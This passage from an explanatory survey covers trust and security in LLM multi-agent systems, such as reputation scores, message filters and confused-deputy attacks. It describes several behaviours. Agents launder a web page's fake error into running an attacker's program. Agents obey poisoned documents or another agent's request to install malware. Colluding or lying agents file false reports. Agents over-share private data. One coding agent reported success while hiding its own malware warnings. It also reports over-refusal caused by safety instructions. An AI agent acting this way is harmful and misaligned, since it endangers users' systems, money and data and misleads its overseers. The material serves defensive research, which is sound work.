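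| Adversary | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine agent | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Colluding agents | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Contradicting agents | 10 | 23 | 14 |

In nearly all the cases where collusion didn't succeed, the system went along with the harmful task but failed to complete it. Sometimes one of the colluding agents did its part and the other didn't. The benchmark records refusals separately, and there were almost none, so the low figures for collusion don't mean that the teams noticed it.

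These results are only a partial test of the reliable-report claim. The benchmark allows Byzantine and colluding agents extra, harmful tools, so they may do damage even if no other agent believes them. Contradicting agents have only the normal tools and must rely on what they tell the others, so their row is the closest to a test of false reports. They did the most harm in Round Robin, where no orchestrator oversees the work. Most of the models tested are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

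### Two studies that rank topologies in opposite order

Two studies of faulty reports appear to support opposite ways of connecting agents. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found hierarchical teams the most robust. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that hierarchical teams almost always failed, while flat ones succeeded about half the time.

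Huang and colleagues tested six systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In each system they made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in hierarchical systems, 10.5 percent in flat ones and 23.7 percent in linear ones, where work passes in one direction along a chain. The type of task mattered about as much. Across all the systems, performance fell by 22.6 percent on code generation and 4.7 percent on translation.

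Zhou and colleagues interfered with the messages between agents, but not with the agents themselves. Some messages never arrived, and others were late, incomplete, altered, or outdated. Across 100 tasks, flat teams succeeded in 53.0 percent of the runs with a fault, compared with 3.3 percent for sequential teams and 3.2 percent for hierarchical ones.

The two studies use the same words for different designs.

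| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | One agent's work contains errors | A message is lost, late, incomplete, altered or outdated |
| Hierarchical | For example, two agents debate and a judge decides | A supervisor relies on one worker |
| Flat | Agents send messages to each other in both directions | A chain, plus a direct link from the worker to the agent that decides |
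| Most robust | Hierarchical | Flat |

In the debate system, the judge receives answers from two agents that worked on the same problem. If one agent is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer, and Huang and colleagues think this is why hierarchy did best. The supervisor that Zhou and colleagues tested has only one worker, so if the worker's message doesn't arrive, the supervisor has no other source of information. Their flat team has a backup route for that message.

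Their choice of faults favoured the flat team as well. Five of the six faults in their main experiment occurred at the step where the worker hands over its evidence, which the extra link duplicates. When a message went missing there, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. The difference was less than one point when the fault came before the two routes separated. If the worker had made the mistake, as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, both routes would presumably have carried it.

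Hierarchy also did well in the older study partly because Huang and colleagues corrupted a debater or a problem-solver, never the judge. When Abedini and colleagues moved their attacker from the edge of the network to the centre, its success rate rose from 24 to 65 percent. A hierarchy can therefore defend well against a faulty worker but poorly against a faulty orchestrator.

The studies also define success differently. Zhou and colleagues sometimes required the delivered evidence to support the final answer. In one run the answer was correct, but three pieces of evidence were lost along the way, so the run counted as a failure. Under a more lenient standard, the sequential and hierarchical teams might have done better than 3 percent.

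### Faults that nobody notices

The extra route was much less useful against silent faults, which gave no immediate sign of a problem. Among the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records, 20.7 percent were silent. This figure rose to 76.2 percent when a message arrived with part of its content missing, because the message still read normally and the next agent accepted it. In a matched comparison, silent failures occurred in 17.6 percent of runs with the sequential team and 16.6 percent with the flat team, although the flat team had far fewer failures overall.

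Reviewing what agents say to each other can catch some of these errors. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to review and correct those messages. In the two systems that needed it most, this recovered up to 96.4 percent of the lost performance. Zhou and colleagues tested a check that fetches evidence again when it is missing or inconsistent. In their main test of this check, success with incomplete messages rose from 55.6 to 100 percent.

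Fetching the evidence again worked only if at least one route to it was still uncorrupted. In a sequential team, the protections raised successful runs from 0 of 18 to 18 of 18 when the fault affected only the first delivery. When it also affected repeat deliveries, all 18 runs failed. Forwarding another copy of the corrupted evidence didn't help because the copy contained the same errors.

The same limit applies to the search agent that missed the second page of results. The planner can recover a lost report by asking for it again, but asking again for a wrong report returns the same wrong answer.

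## Trust that agents earn by their conduct

A planner that has bought flights through the airline's agent before can judge the next fare by how the agent's earlier reports turned out, as well as by the message itself. Researchers began turning such histories into numbers long before LLM agents existed. In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) set out to make trust something a program could calculate and act on.

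Marsh's agents have three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's general readiness to trust anyone, general trust is its trust in a particular agent it knows, and situational trust is its trust in that agent for a particular job. A planner might trust the airline's agent to state a departure time but not to recommend a seat. The planner would cooperate only if its situational trust exceeded a cooperation threshold, which depends on the risk and the other agent's competence. Two agents with the same history can reach different trust values, because an optimist uses the highest value from its past and a pessimist uses the lowest.

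### Counting good and bad encounters

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for online markets, where legal action often costs more than the transaction is worth. After r good encounters and s bad ones, an agent's score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This score is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown probability. It estimates the chance that the next encounter will be good. An agent with no history scores 0.5, and one with eight good encounters and two bad ones scores 0.75.

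The planner can compare the score with the threshold set by the stakes, which was 0.84 for the offer that could save the traveller $80 or lose her $420. A score of 0.75 is too low, but an agent with 98 good encounters and one bad one scores 0.98 and passes.

But the 98 good encounters may have been answers about baggage, and the bad one may have been a false fare that cost a traveller $420. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from more valuable transactions. If a $420 booking counts as one encounter, an answer about baggage, worth perhaps $1, counts as 1/420 of one. The 98 answers then raise the agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.55, so it can't earn enough trust to handle a booking by getting trivial questions right.

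They also reduce the weight of old encounters, multiplying it by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 after each new encounter. With a factor of 0.9, a long and perfect history counts as only ten good encounters and gives a score of 0.92. One betrayal lowers the score to 0.83, just below the threshold in the example, and a single good encounter then raises it to 0.84, just above the threshold. Forgetting therefore makes the score respond faster to a betrayal, but it also lets the agent recover from one almost at once.

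None of these adjustments prevents the first betrayal, because relying on the score means assuming that an agent will keep behaving as it has. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other.

### When the raters collude

An agent that relies on other agents' ratings must decide which raters to believe. Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to raters who have a poor reputation themselves. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina apply the same idea to a whole network at once in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, in which anonymous computers, called peers, were spreading fake files.

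Each peer counts its satisfactory downloads from every other peer and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It sets any negative totals to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. This stops a peer from giving its friends unlimited ratings. If cᵢⱼ is the rating that peer i gives peer j, then peer j's overall trust is

tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + apⱼ.

The sum weights each rating by the rater's own trust, and the network repeats the calculation until the values settle. The last term gives a fixed share of the trust, a, to peers that the designers trust in advance, where pⱼ is peer j's part of that share.

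An invented example shows why this term is necessary. Two honest agents, A and B, mostly rate each other, but A gives a tenth of its rating to X, which once served it well. X and its partner Y rate only each other. Without the term, a tenth of A's trust passes to X in every round and none comes back, so X and Y end up with all the trust in the network. If a is 0.2 and the designers trust A in advance, X and Y end up with 19 percent between them. If the designers mistakenly choose X instead, X and Y again end up with all the trust.

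In simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70 percent of the peers colluded. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no peer trusted in advance may belong to the colluding group, and suggest choosing very few such peers, for example the network's designers. The system therefore still assumes that a few peers are honest. One company can vouch for its own agents in this way, but competing airlines and travel companies may not agree on who should vouch for all of their agents.

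EigenTrust also assumes that peers who provide genuine files are likely to rate others honestly. This is less plausible when the raters compete. An airline's agent could quote its own fares correctly and still give a rival's agent bad ratings. Recruiting false raters is also easy when one person can run many agents, as on Moltbook, where researchers could identify far fewer people than agents.

### New names and first encounters

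An agent with a bad reputation can try to escape it by changing its name. An agent with two good encounters and five bad ones has a beta score of 0.33, which returns to 0.5 under a new name. Kamvar and colleagues want newcomers to have no such advantage, so in their system a peer that nobody has rated gets no trust unless the designers trust it in advance.

This makes it hard for an honest newcomer to get its first job, which designers call the cold-start problem. Starting at 0.5 makes this easier, since five good encounters then raise a newcomer to 0.86, enough for the $420 booking. But a fraudster can complete five cheap bookings honestly and cheat on the sixth. A stricter threshold makes both wait longer, but it deters the fraudster only if building a new reputation costs more than one betrayal brings in. That cost is very low if an agent can take a new name without anyone connecting it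 to its owner.

The opposite problem occurs when an LLM agent keeps its name but its owner replaces the model or rewrites the prompt. The agent then keeps a reputation that it earned under the old version. A forgetting factor helps only after the new version has misbehaved often enough to lower the score.

### Credit for each agent's contribution

Several agents in an LLM team usually contribute to one answer, so it isn't obvious whose credibility score should change when the answer is wrong. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, divide the credit or blame according to how much each agent influenced the answer.

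Every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5. After each question, a judge grades the team's answer with a reward R between −1 and 1, and the system estimates each agent's contribution C. The new score is

new score = old score × (1 + ηCR),

where η sets how fast scores change. Suppose η is 0.2 and the team gives a completely wrong answer. An agent responsible for 60 percent of that answer falls from 0.5 to 0.44. An honest agent that the others outvoted, with a contribution of 5 percent, falls only to 0.495.

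Ebrahimi and colleagues measure contributions in two ways. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages how much adding an agent's answer would change the reward for each possible group of the other agents. If the agents talk to one another, each possible team would have to discuss the question afresh, and five agents can form 31 teams, so a judge model reads the conversation and estimates the contributions instead. For the next question, the system either uses the scores to weight each agent's answer in an average or gives them to a coordinator model that writes the final answer.

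Most of the tests used teams of two honest agents and three instructed to introduce subtle errors, all running on small models. In nearly every comparison, the coordinator was more accurate with the scores than without them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 65 to 75.5 percent when the agents exchanged messages over random links. The exception was Mistral 7B on open-ended research questions, where accuracy fell from 84 to 77 percent when the agents formed a chain.

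On GSM8K, however, a simple majority vote did better than credibility scoring, even though most of the agents were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes in estimating contributions. They also found that adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer after discussion, which makes such adversaries fairly easy to defend against.

The method also depends heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 percent. Even GPT-4o mini often misjudged code. On 50 programming problems, a single agent solved 32 percent before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved 16 percent when its agents were linked in a chain and 12 percent when they were linked at random. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that giving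 the judge the task directly might then be more effective. The scores are more useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as when the travel company checks whether a booked seat existed.

### Signs of trouble in a model's attention

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to judge each message as it arrives, before the task's outcome is known. The method uses an LLM's attention, the numbers that set how strongly each piece of text influences the model's processing of the rest. An LLM has many attention heads, each with its own pattern.

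They wrote or collected more than 20,000 messages. Some were sound, and each of the others had one of six faults: it was false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. In their illustrative example, faulty messages drew more attention than sound ones, and across the dataset different faults activated different attention heads. They therefore trained six simple classifiers to estimate, from the attention pattern, how likely a message is to have each fault.

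While the agents work, a separate model reads every message they send each other. If the probability of any fault exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message. Before blocking a doubtful factual claim, it has another model check the claim with Google Search. It also keeps a record for each agent and removes an agent if more than 80 percent of its messages over the last 20 questions were faulty.

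The system detected between 77 and 90 percent of malicious messages in the main tests, and wrongly flagged about 7 to 10 percent of messages in runs without an attack. One attack rewrites messages in transit to make the team refuse its task. On physics questions, with four agents in a chain, the filter reduced this attack's success rate from 92.5 to 14.1 percent. Another attack makes one agent's instructions malicious. It raised the error rate on the same questions from 41.7 to 69.3 percent, which the filter reduced to 51.4 percent. When there was no attack, the filter raised the error rate by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

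Attention predicted factual accuracy much less reliably than it predicted the other five qualities. With a single threshold and no web search, the factual classifier flagged 33 percent of messages that contained no factual error, compared with 10 percent or less for the other classifiers. A false claim that the cheapest seat costs $420 can be clear, logical, relevant and well written, and a web search may not reveal which seats the airline's agent left out.

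The agent records caught every attacker in the tests and flagged no honest agents, but these attackers misbehaved persistently. If the filter caught lies and raised false alarms at the rates above, an agent that lied in half its messages would have fewer than half flagged on average, so it would normally stay in the team. He and colleagues also consider an agent that behaves well at first to build trust. They argue that the message filter would catch its later lies and that the record would then expose it, but they didn't test this. The adaptive attacker of Abedini and colleagues answered a set of test questions correctly before it began to lie, which is a reason to doubt such a defence until it has been tested.

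### Saying and showing trust

Reputation systems for LLM agents might ask the agents how much they trust one another. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, tested whether the answers would match the agents' behaviour. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and each model talked only to a copy of itself.

The researchers tried to build trust through a short friendly conversation, a prewritten dialogue, or a system prompt that described an existing relationship, sometimes combined with a conversation. They then measured trust in three ways. The first was a psychological questionnaire, with questions such as whether the other was "thoroughly dependable". The second was a set of investment games, in which an agent could send money to a partner that would receive a multiple of it and might return some. The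 third was a persuasion test, in which the partner tried to change the agent's answer to a contentious question or its choice between two politicians. For each question, the partner used the same argument regardless of how the researchers had tried to build trust.

The three measures gave conflicting results. Combining a trusting system prompt with friendly conversation made the agents change their answers to contentious questions 17 to 25 percentage points more often, depending on the prompt, but it reduced the share of a $100,000 budget that they invested by 1 to 13 points. An owner who looked only at the investment game would conclude that the agents had become more cautious, although they had also become easier to persuade.

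Across all the trust-building methods, the correlations between different kinds of measure ranged from slightly positive to −0.54, the lowest being between answers about faith in the partner and investments from a $1,000 budget. The exact values are uncertain because they are based on only 24 variations of the methods, averaged over three older models. They are still a good reason not to treat an agent's stated trust as a measure of how easily another agent could mislead it.

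The experiments used single conversations with no reputation scores. But if friendly conversation can raise an agent's stated trust in a partner, it may also raise the agent's rating of that partner, even if the partner behaves no better. A record of outcomes, such as whether the airline honoured a booking, avoids this problem.

### Trusted agents learn more than they need

Even an accurate trust score can do harm if agents share too much with those that score high. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,488 conversations in which one agent held sensitive information and another needed help with a task. The 19 scenarios were about companies, deep-sea archaeology and a colony on Mars. In a typical case, a project manager's agent needs the total cost of a team, and the agent that can provide it also has every member's name, salary and home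 address.

Xu and colleagues set the first agent's trust in the other to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They counted how often the first agent disclosed more than the task required, which they call over-exposure. The table gives the percentage of conversations with over-exposure when the agents ran in the AgentScope framework.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5 | 34 | 41 |
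| DeepSeek | 12 | 42 | 50 |
| Qwen | 13 | 37 | 56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 22 | 71 |

Over-exposure rose with trust for every model and also depended on the framework. With DeepSeek at the lowest trust level, the rate was 12 percent in AgentScope and 38 percent in AutoGen.

Xu and colleagues call this the trust-vulnerability paradox because they report that higher trust also helped the agents complete their tasks. The evidence for that benefit is much weaker. The reported success rates for Llama-3-8B are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, identical to its over-exposure rates. In some scenarios, success and disclosure may be hard to separate. In one, an employee needs a password to save gold from a burning warehouse, but the manager's instructions forbid sharing it, so an agent that hands it over helps with the rescue and breaks the rule in the same message.

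The scenarios set how far the first agent trusted the other, for instance that it trusted an employee "very much", so the other agent hadn't earned this trust either. The experiment therefore shows what an agent may do when its trust is high, wherever that trust came from. A system that puts an earned score into an agent's prompt could have the same effect.

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. One divides the sensitive information among several agents, so that no single agent can reveal all of it. With Llama-3-8B, over-exposure fell from 71 to 38 percent at the highest trust level but rose from 5 to 15 percent at the lowest. They attribute the rise to the extra messages the agents had to exchange. The other defence adds a guardian agent that coaches the first agent and checks what it is about to disclose. This defence reduced over-exposure at the highest trust level to 36 percent. Neither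 defence changes how the agents arrive at the trust level.

### Permissions that depend on the weakest layer

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) has a controller decide on access instead of the trusting agent. The controller calculates trust and grants or withdraws permissions accordingly. The paper divides trust into five layers: whether an agent's statements are reliable, whether it behaves cooperatively, whether it keeps to its role, whether it is accountable to others, and whether it complies with the institution's rules.

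Each layer has its own beta score with a forgetting factor, and a failure can count more than a success. If failures count three times as much, an agent that passes 90 percent of a layer's checks ends up with a trust value of 0.75 for that layer.

The controller then combines the layers with a generalised mean:

Φ = (Σ αₗTₗᵖ)^(1/p).

Tₗ is the trust in layer l, αₗ is the layer's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weights shift towards the layers that have recently caused the most harm. The exponent p determines how far a strong layer can compensate for a weak one. The table shows the result for three equally weighted layers with trust values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.

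| Way of combining the layers | Combined trust |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.54 |
| p = −6, the value in the simulation | 0.36 |
| Weakest link (p → −∞) | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.55, this agent would keep its permission under the arithmetic mean but lose it under the other three. Nipu and colleagues allow only negative values of p, which rules out the arithmetic mean.

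Before taking the mean, the controller also reduces the trust in any layer that depends on a weak one, because cooperative behaviour is of little use if the agent's statements are unreliable. If the weak layer in the example is reliability and the other two depend on it with a strength of 0.5, each of them falls from 0.9 to 0.585, and the harmonic mean falls from 0.54 to 0.44.

An agent gets a permission only if its combined trust is high enough and the layers that matter most for that permission also pass their own thresholds. The controller repeats this test at every step and withdraws the permission if the agent fails. Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent whose reliability collapses can't keep high-risk permissions by staying friendly and cooperative. With five equally weighted layers and p = −6, a reliability value of 0.3 keeps the combined trust below 0.4, however high the other layers'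 values are.

The system was tested only in a numerical simulation, without any LLMs. After 80 steps, the simulated agent's reliability fell from about 90 to 30 percent while its cooperative behaviour stayed at 93 percent. The controller withdrew its permission after 3.1 steps on average.

With the simulation's settings, trust in the reliability layer falls only from about 0.75 to 0.68 in three steps, so the combined trust must have been close to the threshold before the collapse. An honest agent might therefore also lose its permission after a short run of bad luck. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

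The proof also assumes that every layer has an informative check. Checking reliability requires finding out whether the agent's statements were true, and the travel company can't do that for the seats that the airline's agent didn't mention. And the proof covers only an agent whose reliability is already low in the controller's records. If the airline's agent quotes every fare correctly until it can gain from a $5,000 booking, all five layers are still high when it makes the false offer.

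## When a request from another agent is taken as authorised

In the travel-booking system, the payment agent is allowed to charge the traveller's card, but the airline's agent is not. Suppose the airline's agent tells the planner that the hold on a seat will lapse unless someone pays a $40 fee. To keep the seat, the planner instructs the payment agent to pay, and the payment agent charges the card. The airline has now collected $40 from a card it had no permission to use, and nobody asked the traveller, who had agreed to pay for a flight, about the fee.

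In computer security, the payment agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. Nobody has broken into the payment agent, and it has stayed within its permissions. A bank that checked whether the agent may charge this card would find that it may. The bank would need to know who wanted the charge, and the agent's request doesn't include that information.

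The payment agent relied on the inherited-authority claim, that a request from a participating agent carries the principal's permission. This fails once an outsider can get the planner to ask for something the traveller hasn't approved. A high trust score for the planner wouldn't prevent the charge, because the planner has been honest throughout.

### A web page that gets its own code run

Triedman and colleagues tested whether an outsider could exploit this without controlling any agents. They used AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and changed the default settings as little as possible. In their main experiment, a user asks the system to look at an attacker's web page, which contains a false error message. If the system follows the message, it downloads and runs the attacker's program, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

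The table shows the percentage of trials in which the program ran, with roughly 60 trials for each combination of model and orchestrator. Selector is an AutoGen orchestrator that resembles Magentic-One but has no task ledger.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 | 58 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 | 64 |
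| AutoGen, fixed order | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 | 58 |
| CrewAI | 62 | 43 | – | – | 53 |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 | 45 |

The published averages range from 45 to 64 percent. Most are lower than the simple average of the same row, so they may be too low. The simple averages range from about 49 to 77 percent. Results also vary widely between models, especially in MetaGPT, which the averages don't show.

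GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, and it refused outright in 72 percent of those trials. But it ran the attacker's program in 58 to 90 percent of trials when the request came from a web page by way of other agents. The contrast is weaker for the two Gemini models, which complied with about 40 percent of direct requests. An owner who had tested GPT-4o only with harmful requests from users would have thought it safe. Three standard prompt-injection texts almost never worked, so a test with those would have been reassuring too.

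### How the request gains authority

Whoever wrote the web page has no authority over the orchestrator. But the agent that opens the page reports the error as genuine, and the orchestrator receives it as a status report from its own team. The orchestrator then looks for a way around the error and orders another agent to run the program. That agent's role is to carry out the orchestrator's instructions. Triedman and colleagues compare this to laundering, because each agent that passes the request on makes it look more legitimate.

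The origin of a request is harder to find in a longer chain of agents. In its research on networks of agents, Microsoft reports that information can pass through a series of unaware agents, leaving no single agent well placed to trace an attack to its source.

Two of the four claims inside the shared-goal assumption fail in this attack. The reliable-report claim fails first, because the error report is false. The inherited-authority claim fails when the last agent runs a program that the user never asked anyone to run. Either of two changes would stop the attack. The orchestrator could verify the error before acting on it, or the last agent could refuse to run anything from outside without the user's approval. The second change works even if the orchestrator accepts the false report.

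Ignoring error reports would also stop the attack, but the orchestrator could then no longer try something else when a download fails. This ability is a large part of what makes an orchestrator useful, and the attack depends on it.

A fixed order of agents offered no protection, because the code-running agent gets its turn anyway and the attacker only has to influence what it does on that turn. Magentic-One's ledgers didn't help much either, since a team that follows a false error message can seem to be making good progress.

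Some runs failed in ways the attacker hadn't planned. In several CrewAI trials, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator saw the report but not the warnings, and ordered the agent to run the program. In an AutoGen trial, the user asked about one harmless file. The agents described it correctly, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it, although the user had only authorised them to read the first file.

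### When another agent asks

A second experiment compared requests from different sources. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install malicious software. They tested 18 models in three ways:

- A person sends the agent a malicious prompt. This worked on 17 models, or 94.4 percent.
- An innocent user asks a question, and the agent looks up a document in which an attacker has hidden the instruction. This worked on 15 models, or 83.3 percent.
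- One agent reads the poisoned document but has no access to the command line, so it asks a second agent to do the work. This worked on all 18.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that LLMs treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safeguards to them than to people. In their tests, 15 models carried out a task planted in a poisoned document, and 18 carried out the same task when another agent requested it. The three models that account for the difference, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, ignored the poisoned document every time.

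In these percentages, a model counts as vulnerable if the attack worked at least once. Each model was tested on six versions of the malicious prompt, with up to three attempts at each, so a model that refused 17 times and complied once counts the same as one that always complied. Lupinacci and colleagues also give the results for each version, which are more informative. The table shows how many of the six versions worked on each of some of the models.

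| Model | Direct prompt | Poisoned document | Another agent's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Across all 18 models, about 74 percent of direct prompts from a person worked, compared with 58 percent of poisoned documents and 81 percent of requests from another agent. The average gap between a person and an agent is fairly small. Another agent's request worked in more versions than a person's on six models, in fewer on five, and in the same number on seven. The increase from person to agent was largest on the models that resisted people best, such as Llama 4 and the two Claude models, which are also the ones an owner would be most likely to choose for their safety.

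### Did it matter who asked?

The requests in the tests differed in wording as well as source. The direct prompts and poisoned documents surrounded the malicious task with text meant to override the model's caution, for instance by claiming that the task was urgent. The first agent left this text out when it passed the task on, so the second agent received only the task itself.

Manipulative text can persuade a model, but it can also alert the model to an attack. Claude 4 Sonnet may have refused a person's prompt because it looked like an attack, and complied with an agent's request because it looked like ordinary work. None of the researchers' three tests had a person send the bare task or an agent send the full manipulative text, so the effect of the sender cannot be separated from the effect of the wording.

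A follow-up experiment strengthens the doubt. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the command line with a tool meant only for testing network connections and retested three of the models. The direct prompt and the poisoned document still worked on all three, but the request from another agent worked on none. The second agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. If these models simply trusted agents more than people, the request should have worked at least as well as the direct prompt. With a file-search tool that can also start other programs, the request succeeded on all three models.

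This pattern also fits another explanation from Lupinacci and colleagues, that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. In the direct test, five models recognised the task as malicious and carried it out anyway. On this account, the second agent treated having the tools as authorisation, and the identity of the sender mattered less. Training a model to be suspicious of other agents would help if the first explanation is right, while an owner who gives the agent a narrower tool would reduce the risk under either.

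The second agent's role also made it likely to comply. According to its instructions, other agents would call on it to complete operations. It had no contact with the user, so it couldn't ask whether the user wanted the task done.

Splitting the work also meant that neither agent had all the evidence. The first agent could see the suspicious text in the document but couldn't run anything, and the second could run the program but had never seen the document. A single agent with access to both would have had a better chance of connecting the text to the program, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 apparently did so when they worked alone. Splitting a task among agents has this drawback even if the models treat every sender alike.

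Lupinacci and colleagues point to production systems and popular open-source projects that give an agent unrestricted access to a command line, which an owner might think no sensible company would do. However, their prompts included only a brief request to work securely, and a careful developer would add more. The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several generations of replacements, so neither set of percentages is a good estimate for a system built today. The experiments are much stronger evidence that an outsider with no access to any agent can get an agent with powerful tools to use them, because this worked with models from several companies and in several frameworks.

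### The same mistake in ordinary software

Programs other than LLMs can also become confused deputies. Many agents connect to tools and data through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported one type of flaw in MCP servers to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and all five have fixed it.

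In each case, the server sent a request to an address supplied by an agent without checking where the address led. Such a server may be able to reach internal systems that outsiders can't. Anyone who can influence the agent, for example through a web page it reads, can then reach those systems through the server. The server treated the agent's request as legitimate, much as the payment agent treated the planner's.

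JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents. One fetched from any address the caller supplied. The developers had evidently thought of the danger, because the other tool checked each address against a list of approved sites.

In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would make the same mistake. The five cases fit his prediction, but estimating how common the flaw is would require knowing how many servers he examined without finding it. The cases also don't test whether one LLM agent obeys another, because the error was in conventional code that could have checked the address.

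*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and reaches a related conclusion. It traces every attack it covers on agents' use of tools to a single cause, misplaced trust in whoever appears to be the principal. One person classified all the papers, so the finding of a single cause may partly reflect how the categories were defined.

### Making agents warier

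An obvious response is to make agents more suspicious of requests. A small fraction of the agents in Microsoft's network adopted protective behaviours, which limited how far attacks spread. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the downsides of such wariness in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*.

Researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager and an engineer that controls a robot. After the agents had begun a normal project, the researchers sent one of them a message designed to cause an explosion. They never sent it directly to the manager or the engineer, so it normally had to spread from agent to agent to cause harm. With no defence in place, the laboratory avoided the explosion in 76.7 percent of simulations.

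Peigné and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. One was safety instructions that warned the agents about suspicious messages. The other was "vaccines", which were false memories in each agent's history of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. Each kind had a passive version, in which the agent only refused the request, and an active version, in which it also tried to stop the request from spreading.

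A separate experiment measured how many unusual but harmless instructions the agents accepted. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defence | Explosion avoided, % | Harmless requests accepted, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive instructions | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active instructions | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

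Safety instructions made the laboratory safer but the agents much less cooperative. The trade-off was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It avoided every explosion with either set of instructions, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7 percent to 26.1 percent with the passive instructions and 16.7 percent with the active ones. The instructions made GPT-3.5 both less cooperative and more likely to cause an explosion.

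The instructions can be worth the extra refusals only if attacks are common or very expensive. Passive instructions prevented about 10.5 explosions per hundred attacks and led to about 35 extra refusals per hundred unusual but harmless requests. If a system receives one attack for every thousand such requests, the instructions cause about 3,300 extra refusals for each successful attack they prevent. At $10 per refusal, a successful attack would have to cost at least $33,000 to justify them. This estimate is rough, because one experiment measured a whole team and the other a single agent. A laboratory explosion would easily cost more than that, but a wrongly purchased $420 seat would cost far less.

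The trade-off may not be inevitable, since the vaccines improved safety without reducing average cooperation. They may work better than a general warning because they show the model an example of a malicious request. But the evidence comes from one simulated laboratory and 12 attack messages, with 36 simulations for each model and defence. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple attacks, and that accepting odd requests is an imperfect measure of how well agents work together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists the trade-off between security and performance among its open questions.

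Even an agent that judges well which requests look strange can misjudge which are authorised. If a traveller asks for two adjacent seats because she is bringing a cello, a wary payment agent might refuse to charge her for the second one, even though she approved it. It might also make unauthorised payments that look normal, such as the $40 fee to hold a seat or an ordinary fare that she has told the planner not to pay yet. To get all of these right, the payment agent needs a record of what the traveller approved, which neither the airline's agent nor the planner can alter.

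## Verified identity and limited authority

A payment agent can check what a traveller approved if she signs her approval digitally. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose an app on her phone signs "one flight from Melbourne to Sydney, up to $500". If the planner or the airline's agent changes the amount, the signature no longer matches. The payment agent can then refuse any charge that her approval doesn't cover, without working out why the planner requested it.

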